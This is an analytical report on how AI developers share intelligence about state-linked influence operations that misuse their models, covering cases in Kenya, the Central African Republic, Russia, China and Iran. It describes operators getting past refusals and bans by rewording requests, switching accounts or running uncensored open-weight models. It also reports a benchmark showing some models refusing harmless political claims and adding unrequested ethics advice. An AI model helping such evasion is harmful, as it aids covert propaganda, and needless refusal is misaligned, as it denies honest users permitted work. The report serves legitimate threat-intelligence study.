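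Neither company has said when OpenAI sent the tip or how long Anthropic took to act on it. The bans in Anthropic's report date from December 2025 to August 2026, so the Kenyan ban must have happened in those nine months. It is also unknown whether OpenAI warned Google or X, and whether the tip went through an industry forum or directly from one investigator to another.

Anthropic also has not said whether it reported back to OpenAI. A reply that included the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer" would have let OpenAI search for them among its own users. OpenAI would also have learned whether its tip was accurate, and investigators who never hear what happened to their tips have less reason to spend time on the next one.

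The case clearly passes the first two tests of sharing, since the tip prompted an investigation and Anthropic then banned an account. The third is harder to judge. OpenAI's first ban may have displaced the operation to Claude, or the operator may have used both models from the start.

Losing Claude was probably a small setback for the operator, who had decided on the messages beforehand and used the model mainly for volume and a natural tone, which many other models could supply. Anthropic did not report any attempt to return, but it would not see if the operator moved to another developer's model.

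### How Anthropic found its nine cases

The table sets the Kenyan operation beside the other eight influence cases in Anthropic's report.

| Case | Source of the lead | Breakout category | What Anthropic wrote about indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Four | Listed the outlets involved, did not mention sharing |
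| Fake newsrooms run by a French agency (GTG-54002) | Own investigation | Two | Published a sample for other companies and offered the full list separately |
| Election platform in Malaysia (GTG-84005) | Own detection | Two | Published them, did not mention sharing |
| Writers for Russian state media (GTG-24015) | Own detection | None given | Shared with industry and research partners |
| Three Iranian institutions (GTG-34001) | Own investigation | Three | Shared with industry and research partners |
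| Fake news in Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | Own investigation | Three | Shared with platforms and other partners |
| People's Mojahedin (GTG-84006) | Own investigation | Two | Published them, did not mention sharing |
| Political posts in Kenya (GTG-54004) | Tip from OpenAI | One | Did not mention sharing |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood by the United Arab Emirates (GTG-84002) | Own investigation | Three | Shared with industry partners |

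The last column may understate how much Anthropic shared. In its account of the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic wrote that it had shared indicators "as in the other operations described here", which, taken literally, includes Kenya. But the Kenyan entry mentions only the ban and the new detection rules, so it is unclear whether X received a list of the fake accounts.

The Malaysian entry is more useful to outsiders than the Kenyan one. For Malaysia, Anthropic published web domains, server addresses, code repositories and account names, so another company could start searching the same day. For Kenya, it published only a picture of some of the accounts, the hashtags and the two marketing names. Anthropic traced the Malaysian operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold a system for manipulating elections. The system managed about a thousand fake X accounts and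 used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 of Malaysia's constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

Anthropic's descriptions of the UAE case conflict. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports. The operator also had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech mentioned the UAE. In the case study, Anthropic says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience, but elsewhere in the report it lists testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" among the activities it observed.

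Anthropic put the UAE operation in Category Three because it ran on several social media platforms, and said a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. Delivering testimony alone might not meet that standard, but it would mean the operation had reached diplomats, which matters more than a hundred more reposts on X.

### The tip about the Central African Republic

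The other tip came from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, whose investigators had already found that the Wagner Group created and funded a radio station in Bangui, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. Their work prompted Anthropic's review, and they also independently confirmed the identities of people in the network.

Anthropic found a Russian speaker in Bangui who used Claude to produce the station's daily content. It linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's influence-campaign arm, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and asked for stories that read like a local journalist's work. The operator also kept records on opposition politicians and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

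Claude also helped the operator manage the staff. It wrote a three-strikes dismissal procedure and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep. Unlike a set of fake accounts on X, the station had real employees whose jobs depended on following the political line.

Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media, including FM radio and global television, carried their content. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast daily on 98.9 FM, and Telegram channels and local news outlets repeated its material. The operators also arranged for the national broadcaster to run stories in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. Anthropic could remove a tool that wrote scripts and contracts but could not stop the broadcasts,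 so the operation probably survived, even though this tip also passes the first two tests.

### What the nine cases can show

Two of the nine cases (22 per cent) involved tips, but the share of all Anthropic's findings that come from tips is unknown, because Anthropic selected the cases and did not say how many influence operations it had found altogether. Tips that led nowhere would not be in the report. Anthropic might also have included a small operation partly because a competitor had reported it, which would make such tips look more common than they are.

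The seven cases that Anthropic found itself don't show that it rarely needs help either. It called its work in Kenya "an internal investigation" too, even though a tip from OpenAI had started it. Anthropic says each case explains who else contributed, so the other seven probably involved few hidden tips, but whoever sends a tip can ask not to be named. The nine cases also cover only leads that Anthropic received. It passed indicators to unnamed "industry partners", which may have been social media platforms, security firms or rival developers.

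The competitor's tip led to the operation with the lowest Breakout rating, and the outside investigators' tip led to the one with the highest. The radio station did not necessarily have the widest reach, since Anthropic did not rate the writers for Russian state media, whose work also went to RT's global broadcasts. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible. Investigators who study Wagner start with what people can hear on the radio or read online, so they tend to find operations that already have an audience. A developer starts with what users type and may catch an operation before anybody has seen its posts. OpenAI's tips could therefore lead to smaller operations than the investigators' tips, without being any less useful.

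The low rating in Kenya may mean that Anthropic acted early, or that the operation would never have mattered much. Early disruption is plausible because the 2027 election was still some way off. However, Anthropic had already seen fake accounts promoting Wandayi, and the operator had been active long enough for OpenAI to ban it and then catch it again. The operation also used only one platform and a formula from shop advertising. I think the operation's limited potential probably explains more of the low rating than early action does, but nobody can know what the operator would have done closer to the election.

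Anthropic also claimed more than it could know when it wrote that the posts had failed to "reach or influence any real people". It cannot see who reads a post on X, and it mentions local influencers in the network, who presumably have some real followers. It had good grounds to say it found no sign of a wider audience, which is enough for Category One.

### Other tips that companies have acknowledged

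In its February and June 2025 reports, OpenAI credits three other private tips. The table quotes the companies' wording and includes the Kenyan case for comparison.

| Recipient and date of report | Sender | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Meta | A job scam, apparently run from Cambodia | "acting on a lead from Meta" |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Not named | Accounts potentially linked to North Korean hackers | "following a tip from a trusted industry partner" |
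| OpenAI, June 2025 | Meta | "Uncle Spam", a Chinese influence operation | "following a lead from our peers at Meta" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI | Political posts in Kenya | "a tip shared by OpenAI about recidivist activity on their platform" |

Meta competes with OpenAI in developing AI models, but it also runs Facebook and Instagram and has investigated influence operations there for years, so its tips may draw on activity it saw on those platforms. The unnamed partner in the North Korean case could be an AI developer, a security firm or some other company. Of the four tips, only the Kenyan one clearly went from one AI developer to another and was based on activity the sender had seen on its own models.

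The "Uncle Spam" operation shows how a company's older research can help a competitor. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of the American debate about tariffs and to make logos for fake groups of US veterans. OpenAI found the content on X and Bluesky, neither of which belongs to Meta. But Meta had already described the same group in 2022 and had noticed that it posted during Chinese working hours, when most Americans were asleep. By 2025 the operators were asking ChatGPT for the best times to reach their audience. OpenAI suggested they might have adapted, possibly in response to details like those Meta had published.

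Meta also supplied the tip behind "No Bell". OpenAI reported its bans on 25 February 2026, and in March Meta reported that it had removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages belonging to a Russian network, according to ADF Magazine. The network targeted at least eight African countries, including Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, where pages carrying "No Bell" material posed as news outlets. If this was the same operation, it lost both its writing tool and its pages, which neither company could have achieved alone.

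Companies that receive a tip sometimes report back. After OpenAI banned a group of romance scammers and shared its findings, Meta investigated and told OpenAI that the activity seemed to come from a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. This supported OpenAI's own judgement that the scammers were in Cambodia. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparable exchange about the Kenyan operator.

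Sharing doesn't always stop an operation. In November 2024 OpenAI disrupted a network that supported Ghana's vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, in the presidential race. The operators had ChatGPT write comments in sets of 30, and many of the network's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments. OpenAI shared information with other companies but did not say when or with which ones. The network's website and social media accounts kept publishing until 8 December, the day after the vote.

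## Operators who use several models: "Stop News" and China's "cyber special operations"

The Kenyan operator needed only one model at a time, so whichever company held the account could read the finished posts. Other operators write a script with one company's model, make the pictures with another's and run a third on their own computers. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly banning people who appeared to use several models. Each developer sees part of such an operation and may not know who can see the rest. A tip between developers might have exposed more of "Stop News", a Russian network of fake news outlets, but it could have done little about a campaign linked to Chinese police, whose teams reportedly ran downloaded models on their own machines.

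### How "Stop News" came back

According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), the company first found the network by investigating indicators that Meta, a competitor, had published in its second-quarter 2024 threat report. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that wrote English, French and Russian text for websites and social media. The activity looked like the work of a marketing company.

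OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a new set of accounts that wrote for the same fake outlets in Africa and Britain. Their French articles criticised France and the United States and praised Russia's role in Africa, while the English ones attacked Ukraine and its supporters. The operators also wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling, which fits the theory that they are a marketing company that does covert work on the side.

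The operators now asked ChatGPT for far fewer images. VIGINUM, the French agency, also reported that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their findings. Its report, *African initiative* (2025), issued jointly with the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS) and Britain's foreign ministry, examined the Russian news agency African Initiative. VIGINUM could not see the operators' prompts, so it was presumably judging what they published. The fall therefore suggests that they had not simply switched to another model for images. Exposure may have changed how they worked, though they may also have decided that video would do better.

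The operators used ChatGPT to write the text for the videos. They pasted in a long Russian text, asked for a short news script, had it translated into French, and then asked for a description and hashtags to help people find the video. In the most elaborate cases, they split the Russian script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each. One resulting TikTok video praised Africa Corps, a Russian force in Africa, and its images matched the prompts.

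OpenAI concluded that the operators had used another company's video tool, but could not confirm which one. Nor could it identify the service that generated the AI newsreader that appeared in many of the videos. A French caption in the Africa Corps video contained a grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI took this as a sign that the caption came from a transcript of the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

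The videos, which depended on tools that OpenAI could not see, drew the operation's largest audience. The YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and the most popular TikTok video had 63,300. By contrast, the X account of the network's main African brand had 172 followers and never got more than four retweets on a post. OpenAI found no evidence that other people had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them.

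### What a tip to a video company could have achieved

OpenAI knew the exact words of the prompts, which made them an unusually good indicator for a video company to search for. A company that found the same words in its own records would have found the operators' account, and perhaps also payment details, the names of other clients, or videos made without ChatGPT. OpenAI could then have learned whether the marketing company was selling the same service elsewhere.

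Knowing whom to tell was difficult. OpenAI would have had to send the prompts to several companies, most of which had nothing to do with the operation. Specialist video companies, which do not qualify for the Frontier Model Forum, might have no regular contact at OpenAI. If the operators had used an open-weight video model on their own computers, no developer would have had any records to search.

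A company that puts a hidden label in its videos could also have checked the clips published on TikTok and YouTube for that label, without any private information from OpenAI. Google would have been a particularly useful recipient of such information because it makes video models and owns YouTube. It could have searched for the prompts and examined the channel.

OpenAI did not mention sending the prompts to anyone, so the case doesn't show how a video company would have responded. Such a tip could easily have passed the first two tests of sharing, but its lasting effect is doubtful. The newsreader's appearance changed several times in the first half of 2025, so the operators could evidently replace a presenter without abandoning the channel. They might have replaced the video tool almost as easily. If the YouTube and TikTok channels had been removed, the operators would have lost about 1,900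 followers on each.

### The plan that ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. OpenAI linked the user to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement.

The user already had a fairly complete plan, which included negative comments about Takaichi, accusations of far-right leanings, and complaints about the cost of living and US tariffs. Fake foreign residents would email Japanese politicians about Takaichi's stance on immigration, and other posts would praise life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a time.

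At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered every theme in the plan except Inner Mongolia. It also listed hashtags the operators had launched, including one that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont".

That phrase is rare enough to search for. OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October onwards. Some carried cartoons about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. One Pixiv user had labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated, but they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. In November, similar accounts switched to a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag.

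The campaign attracted almost no attention. On one YouTube channel, no version of the video had more than four views by 28 November, and the most popular Pixiv cartoon had 108 views. OpenAI may have missed some of the activity because, according to the user's own report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

The refusal denied the operators some advice but apparently delayed them by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since they might have launched in late October anyway. A warning to X or Google after the refusal could have included the target and the themes, but not the accounts or hashtags, which OpenAI learned about only from the status report. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately, it might never have seen that report. It has not said when it banned the account or whether it warned a platform while the campaign was running.

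### What the user claimed about "cyber special operations"

The user also asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. OpenAI could not tell from the reports alone whether they were true, so it searched the open web and public reporting for matching activity.

| What the user's reports claimed | What OpenAI could find elsewhere |
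|---|---|
| Operators launched a hashtag campaign against Takaichi | The same hashtag on several sites, with very little engagement |
| They published private information about more than 20 dissidents on a site called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A site with exactly that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024 |
| They spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 Voice of America report on the hoax, and an X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee |
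| They impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts in the name of the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day |
| One province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams | No independent confirmation of the number |
| Teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 | No confirmation, though OpenAI had earlier caught other users in China who wanted to use open-weight models |
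| Operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident | No confirmation, since this happened offline |

The matches make it likely that the user knew about real operations. One X account connected two of them. It insulted the dissident known as Teacher Li in January 2025 and posted the anti-Takaichi hashtag that November. In 2023, Meta had also attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

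The numbers deserve more caution, because an official who writes a status report has a reason to make the unit look busy. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics and over 300 foreign platforms. The least flattering figures are easier to believe. In one update, the user said that fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or under 0.3 per cent, had received over 300 shares or comments.

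Some other claims in the reports describe more serious harm, with dissidents losing followers, posting less or giving up entirely after harassment. OpenAI could not verify this but warned against dismissing it, since the user also described physical and psychological pressure. The operators' threats might have frightened the people who received them even if nobody read the public posts.

### Models that no developer can monitor

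DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 are open-weight language models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. YOLOv8, another downloadable model, recognises objects in images. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can't withdraw that copy or see or ban the people using it. Users can also modify the copy so that it refuses fewer requests.

A tip to DeepSeek about the Chinese police teams would therefore have achieved nothing if the teams were running its model locally. DeepSeek could look for them among users of its online service, but a Chinese company would take a considerable risk in investigating Chinese police for an American competitor. Use of an open-weight model is easier to monitor when an operator rents access from a hosting company, because that company may hold account data or prompts.

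Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some people had switched to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much friction, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. Klein was speaking about surveillance, and gave no figures or examples of influence operators who had switched.

Axios's example from Mali is weak evidence that bans push operators to other models. A consultant for Mali's intelligence service had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, and Axios wrote that the government "ultimately just deployed" it with other models. But according to Anthropic, Claude helped to write the software, while local models ran inside the finished system. The ban stopped further help from Claude but did not affect the system. The consultant may have planned to use local models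 from the start, perhaps to keep the intercepted data in Mali.

### CopyCop

The Russian network CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a better example of an influence operation that relies on open-weight models. The security company Recorded Future identified it in March 2024, when the network was using language models to copy news articles and give them a political slant (*Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*).

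From the start of 2025 to September, the network created more than 300 websites. They posed as local newspapers, political movements and fact-checkers, and some published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) judged that John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely ran the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers that ran the language models.

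Several clues suggested that these were modified versions of Meta's Llama 3. At a conference in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. In a French television interview, his screen showed a script that called a program for running models locally. One article on a CopyCop site included a reply from the model that listed January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff.

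Recorded Future named two versions of Llama as likely candidates. The evidence that CopyCop was running some model locally is strong, but which model it was is less certain, because models often output the wrong date for their knowledge cutoff.

Using a local model seems to have lowered the quality of CopyCop's output. Articles appeared with model-generated messages that the source text was unclear or that the model could not visit websites. Recorded Future noted that removing a model's safeguards can also make it follow instructions less reliably, and that CopyCop's operators were struggling to get text in a fixed data structure. The French agency behind GTG-54002 had relied on Claude to produce a similar structure so that it could publish automatically.

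CopyCop found an audience despite these mistakes. Recorded Future wrote that CopyCop's stories routinely reached Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and had previously reached Category Five. Most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described fell in Categories One to Three. Recorded Future sells tools for tracking such networks, so it has some interest in describing them as dangerous, but others could examine the domains it published.

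CopyCop's success probably owed little to its language model. The stories that spread often relied on deepfakes, fake whistleblowers and long dossiers, which pro-Russian influencers then promoted. The model mostly rewrote ordinary news to make the websites look real, which even a clumsy model could do. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's original stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news.

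### How often different models refuse

An operator who wants to avoid refusals may not need to download a model, because some developers' models refuse far less often than others. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from eight developers in *InfoOps Bench*. They asked each model to write social media content promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, using four kinds of request, none of which mentioned where the claim came from or whether it was true.

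A model "complied" if its answer repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. Toning the claim down did not count. The researchers also tested the models on harmless political facts, such as Finland's entry into NATO, to see which ones avoided politics altogether.

| Developer | Models tested | Compliance with state-linked claims | Compliance with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|
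| Anthropic | 3 | 9–13% | 70–72% |
| Moonshot | 1 | 25% | 88% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 45–54% | 95–97% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 62–67% | 96% |
| Google | 3 | 64–78% | 97–100% |
| Meta | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Z.ai | 1 | 76% | 99% |
| Mistral | 3 | 88–91% | 95–97% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 complied least, at 9.0 per cent, and Mistral's Ministral 14B complied most, at 90.7 per cent. The Ministral models also made the original claim worse in more than 60 per cent of their answers, for example by inventing details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models almost always wrote a post, but toned down the claim in roughly a quarter to a third of answers.

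The caution behind Anthropic's low figures also affected honest users, since its models failed to repeat almost a third of the harmless claims properly. Haiku often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Caution can also change between versions. Claude Opus 5 complied 13 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for its predecessor.

Models from Chinese developers were restricted in a different way. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving harmless claims but only 18 per cent of those involving well-documented claims critical of China. That restriction would not hinder the police user's colleagues. Moonshot's online service also blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests before its model could answer. This filter is part of the service, so it doesn't affect people who run a downloaded copy of the model.

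Another model, Mistral Small, judged the answers. It agreed with human reviewers about 92 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The requests were all in English, and Quelle and colleagues think compliance would probably be higher in other languages. The benchmark measured only what a model wrote, so it would not detect whether Google bans operators whose requests Gemini does not refuse.

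Bans matter most for models that rarely refuse, because refusals do little to stop an operator from using them. A tip from Anthropic might therefore be more valuable to Google or Mistral than a tip in the other direction. But Mistral's Ministral models and Google's Gemma 4, which complied 78 per cent of the time, are open-weight, so a banned operator could still download them.

### Whether moving costs an operator anything

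If operators can always find another model, bans may only move them to places where nobody can watch them. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after a refusal, and no AI company can ban CopyCop from a model that CopyCop runs on its own servers. A developer that bans an operator can no longer observe the operation, so a ban could be worse than continued monitoring.

Yet many operators go to considerable trouble to keep using commercial models. "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it, and the Kenyan operator also came back after a ban. The Bangladeshi operator kept switching Claude accounts, and when Claude refused parts of the Malaysian operator's work, the operator negotiated milder wording. The Chinese police user's colleagues reportedly had local models, but the user still gave confidential reports to an American company's model to edit. They could have downloaded a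 free model, so they presumably thought the commercial ones were worth the risk.

That evidence is biased because developers see only the operators who stay or return. If an operator leaves for good after a ban, the developer can't tell whether they gave up or began running Llama on their own computer.

The cost of moving also differs between operators, because running a model locally takes suitable computers and someone to maintain them. CopyCop reportedly had GRU funding for this, while a small marketing company might prefer to pay for a subscription. But a small open-weight model can run on a good home computer. Newer ones are much better than the Llama 3 versions that CopyCop seems to have used, so the loss of quality that Recorded Future observed in 2025 is likely to shrink.

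An operator's choice of models can help or hurt its secrecy. A local model hides the prompts from every developer, but CopyCop's model left mistakes that revealed it to anyone who read the websites. An operator who splits work among several commercial models leaves evidence with each company. "Stop News" left its video prompts with OpenAI and probably its finished videos with another company. The companies can combine this evidence only if they share it.

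Bans therefore seem to hinder operators, but only modestly and less over time. Sharing intelligence makes bans more effective by making it harder for operators to move from one commercial model to the next. This may hinder a small firm that depends on subscriptions, but it will hardly affect a state agency with its own servers.

Once an operator uses a local model, leads are more useful to other companies than to AI developers. Recorded Future traced most of CopyCop's American sites to a single server address at a hosting company, and found at least 43 disposable email addresses that the operators had used to register French sites. The hosting company and the email providers could act on those details regardless of which model had written the articles. Platforms can also act against fake accounts, as they reportedly did with those attacking Takaichi, probably without knowing which model the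 operators had used.

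## Public threat reports in 2026 as a way of sharing

To tell a video company about the "Stop News" prompts, OpenAI would first have had to guess which company the operators had used. A public report avoids that problem because every developer can read it, including xAI, Mistral and others outside the Frontier Model Forum. The operators can read it too, so the publisher has to leave out details that would help them hide. OpenAI published reports on influence operations in June, August and October 2026, and some of the cases are far more useful to a competitor than others.

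### June: data centres and tariffs

The June report covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. The first group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Its users asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a power-grid operator pays for guaranteed future supply. They also asked it to edit a work report on running Facebook accounts. The work report recommended building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

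The same users also targeted Chinese people overseas. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and requested messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the failures of American policy.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user described the group's social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a site with comments.

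OpenAI connected this group to X accounts that had claimed since late 2025 that ChatGPT had leaked their personal data. OpenAI called the claims entirely false. The accounts repeatedly promoted posts from "Tech and Tariffs", and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours of each other. OpenAI judged that the two groups were likely part of one network. Separate customers of the same supplier of fake accounts could also produce a similar pattern.

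OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale because it found activity only on X and most posts got little or no engagement. CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns, which would put the data-centre comments in Category Two.

### When a developer reports on its own critics

Besides its stake in data centres, OpenAI had another conflict of interest, because the accounts that alleged a leak were attacking the company itself. CyberScoop said the company was "not a neutral party". Even if all its facts are right, a company in this position can use a small foreign campaign to discredit its critics at home. Some politicians were already suggesting that foreign influence was behind some of the criticism. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said that negative sentiment about data centres was not "organic" and might sometimes be linked to foreign money,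 according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*.

OpenAI did not go that far, since it called the underlying debate legitimate. Ben Nimmo, who wrote the report, told CyberScoop that the operation had not created the debate and showed no signs of success. He called the views of many people on both sides "reasonable" and "sincerely held". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also said there were "legitimate questions about data centres", according to Madhyamam, but accused the party of working to divide Americans.

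PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* was more sceptical, adding in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". Parts of OpenAI's report read like advocacy and would not help an investigator at Google find an account. For example, OpenAI described data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

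OpenAI's conflict of interest gives more reason to doubt its choice of cases than its findings. OpenAI published screenshots of the posts, and there is a precedent from another industry. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had found that Spamouflage attacked rare-earth companies that threatened China's dominance of that market. But OpenAI devoted a whole report to two campaigns that hardly anyone saw, and it might not have published anything about an equally small campaign in favour of data centres.

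Confirmation from a competitor would not remove this doubt, since Anthropic, Google and Microsoft need data centres too. Findings from independent researchers would be more convincing, but the accounts are harder to study because X has suspended at least some of them.

### August: the International Burke Institute

In August, OpenAI reported on the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community that Russian operators had promoted with ChatGPT. The institute's website carried many copied articles, including one on migration policy that it credited to a professor of food science. It also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

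The institute's writing contained clues to its origin. An article on Germany called the country's three-party "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that the article was probably a machine translation. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell how they were connected to the operators.

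OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and asked ChatGPT to summarize their activity in Russian.

Publication let others check the institute's claims. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who had not known the website was using her name, and noticed that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, wrote that the institute also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute insisted it was a legitimate think tank but did not address UNICEF's denial.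 A private tip to another developer would not have reached any of these people, who knew whether they had agreed to take part.

Fortune also found that archived copies of the site showed nothing published before October 2025, although OpenAI's sample included articles dated September. The institute may have backdated some articles, or the archive may have missed them, since it saves websites only at intervals.

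Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that Meta found the institute's accounts on its platforms "after reviewing information shared with us by our peers at OpenAI". OpenAI's own report does not mention sharing its findings. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts. It also found activity that OpenAI could not see from ChatGPT. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertising, some of it paid in Guatemalan quetzales, and created fake analysts on Instagram with AI-generated portraits and videos. They had also posted fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

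Meta learned something new and acted on it, so the case passes the first two tests of sharing. Meta probably learned it from a private tip, since its report covers mainly the first half of 2026 and OpenAI did not publish until 25 August. Meta develops AI models, but here it acted as a platform and did not mention finding the operators among users of its own models.

The institute's website was still online and publishing when Brandt wrote about the operation a week after its exposure. OpenAI could ban the people who promoted the site and Meta could remove their pages, but neither company hosted the site.

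### October: a research centre and seven journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers two operations that posed as independent researchers and journalists. In the first, "Dark Clark", operators in Russia appeared to control the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

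The operators used the Clark identity to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Unlike the Burke Institute, the centre published mostly original work. Lautman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles.

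The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them generate the campaign material itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports discussed pay scales and whom to hire or fire. OpenAI took this as evidence that the operators ran the centre rather than just watching it, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

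A platform would not have seen these internal reports, which also described campaigns outside the centre. In Peru, the operators claimed to have posed as education officials and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Some schools reportedly did so and sent back photographs. The operators then used the events to accuse Ukraine of spreading extremism. In Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz.

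Some of the reports exaggerated the operators' success or credited them with events they had not caused, so OpenAI had to look for confirmation elsewhere. It found the articles about the Peruvian schools in the media. A Polish member of the European Parliament had responded to one of them. The Bolivian government had publicly denied the claim about the water supply.

OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. Johnson, Lautman and Bot Mutiny all report this rating. The member of parliament's response supports the rating most directly, since Category Five depends on amplification by prominent people. The Bolivian denial is weaker support because denying a rumour does not endorse it, though the government presumably responded because the rumour had spread.

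The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven fake journalists to offer editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the fake journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. OpenAI thought the operation resembled the work of a firm for hire, but did not identify who was behind it.

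OpenAI rated this operation Category Four. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The rating reflects where the articles appeared, so it is poor evidence of how many people read them. OpenAI did not name the outlets, so outsiders cannot easily read the articles or ask the editors how they checked the authors.

OpenAI found that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts across the campaigns it investigated, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The October cases suggest that the reach of a campaign that uses AI depends more on how operators distribute their material than on who or what writes it. Most of OpenAI's earlier cases had been in Categories One and Two, which could have given readers the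 impression that operators who use AI rarely reach anyone.

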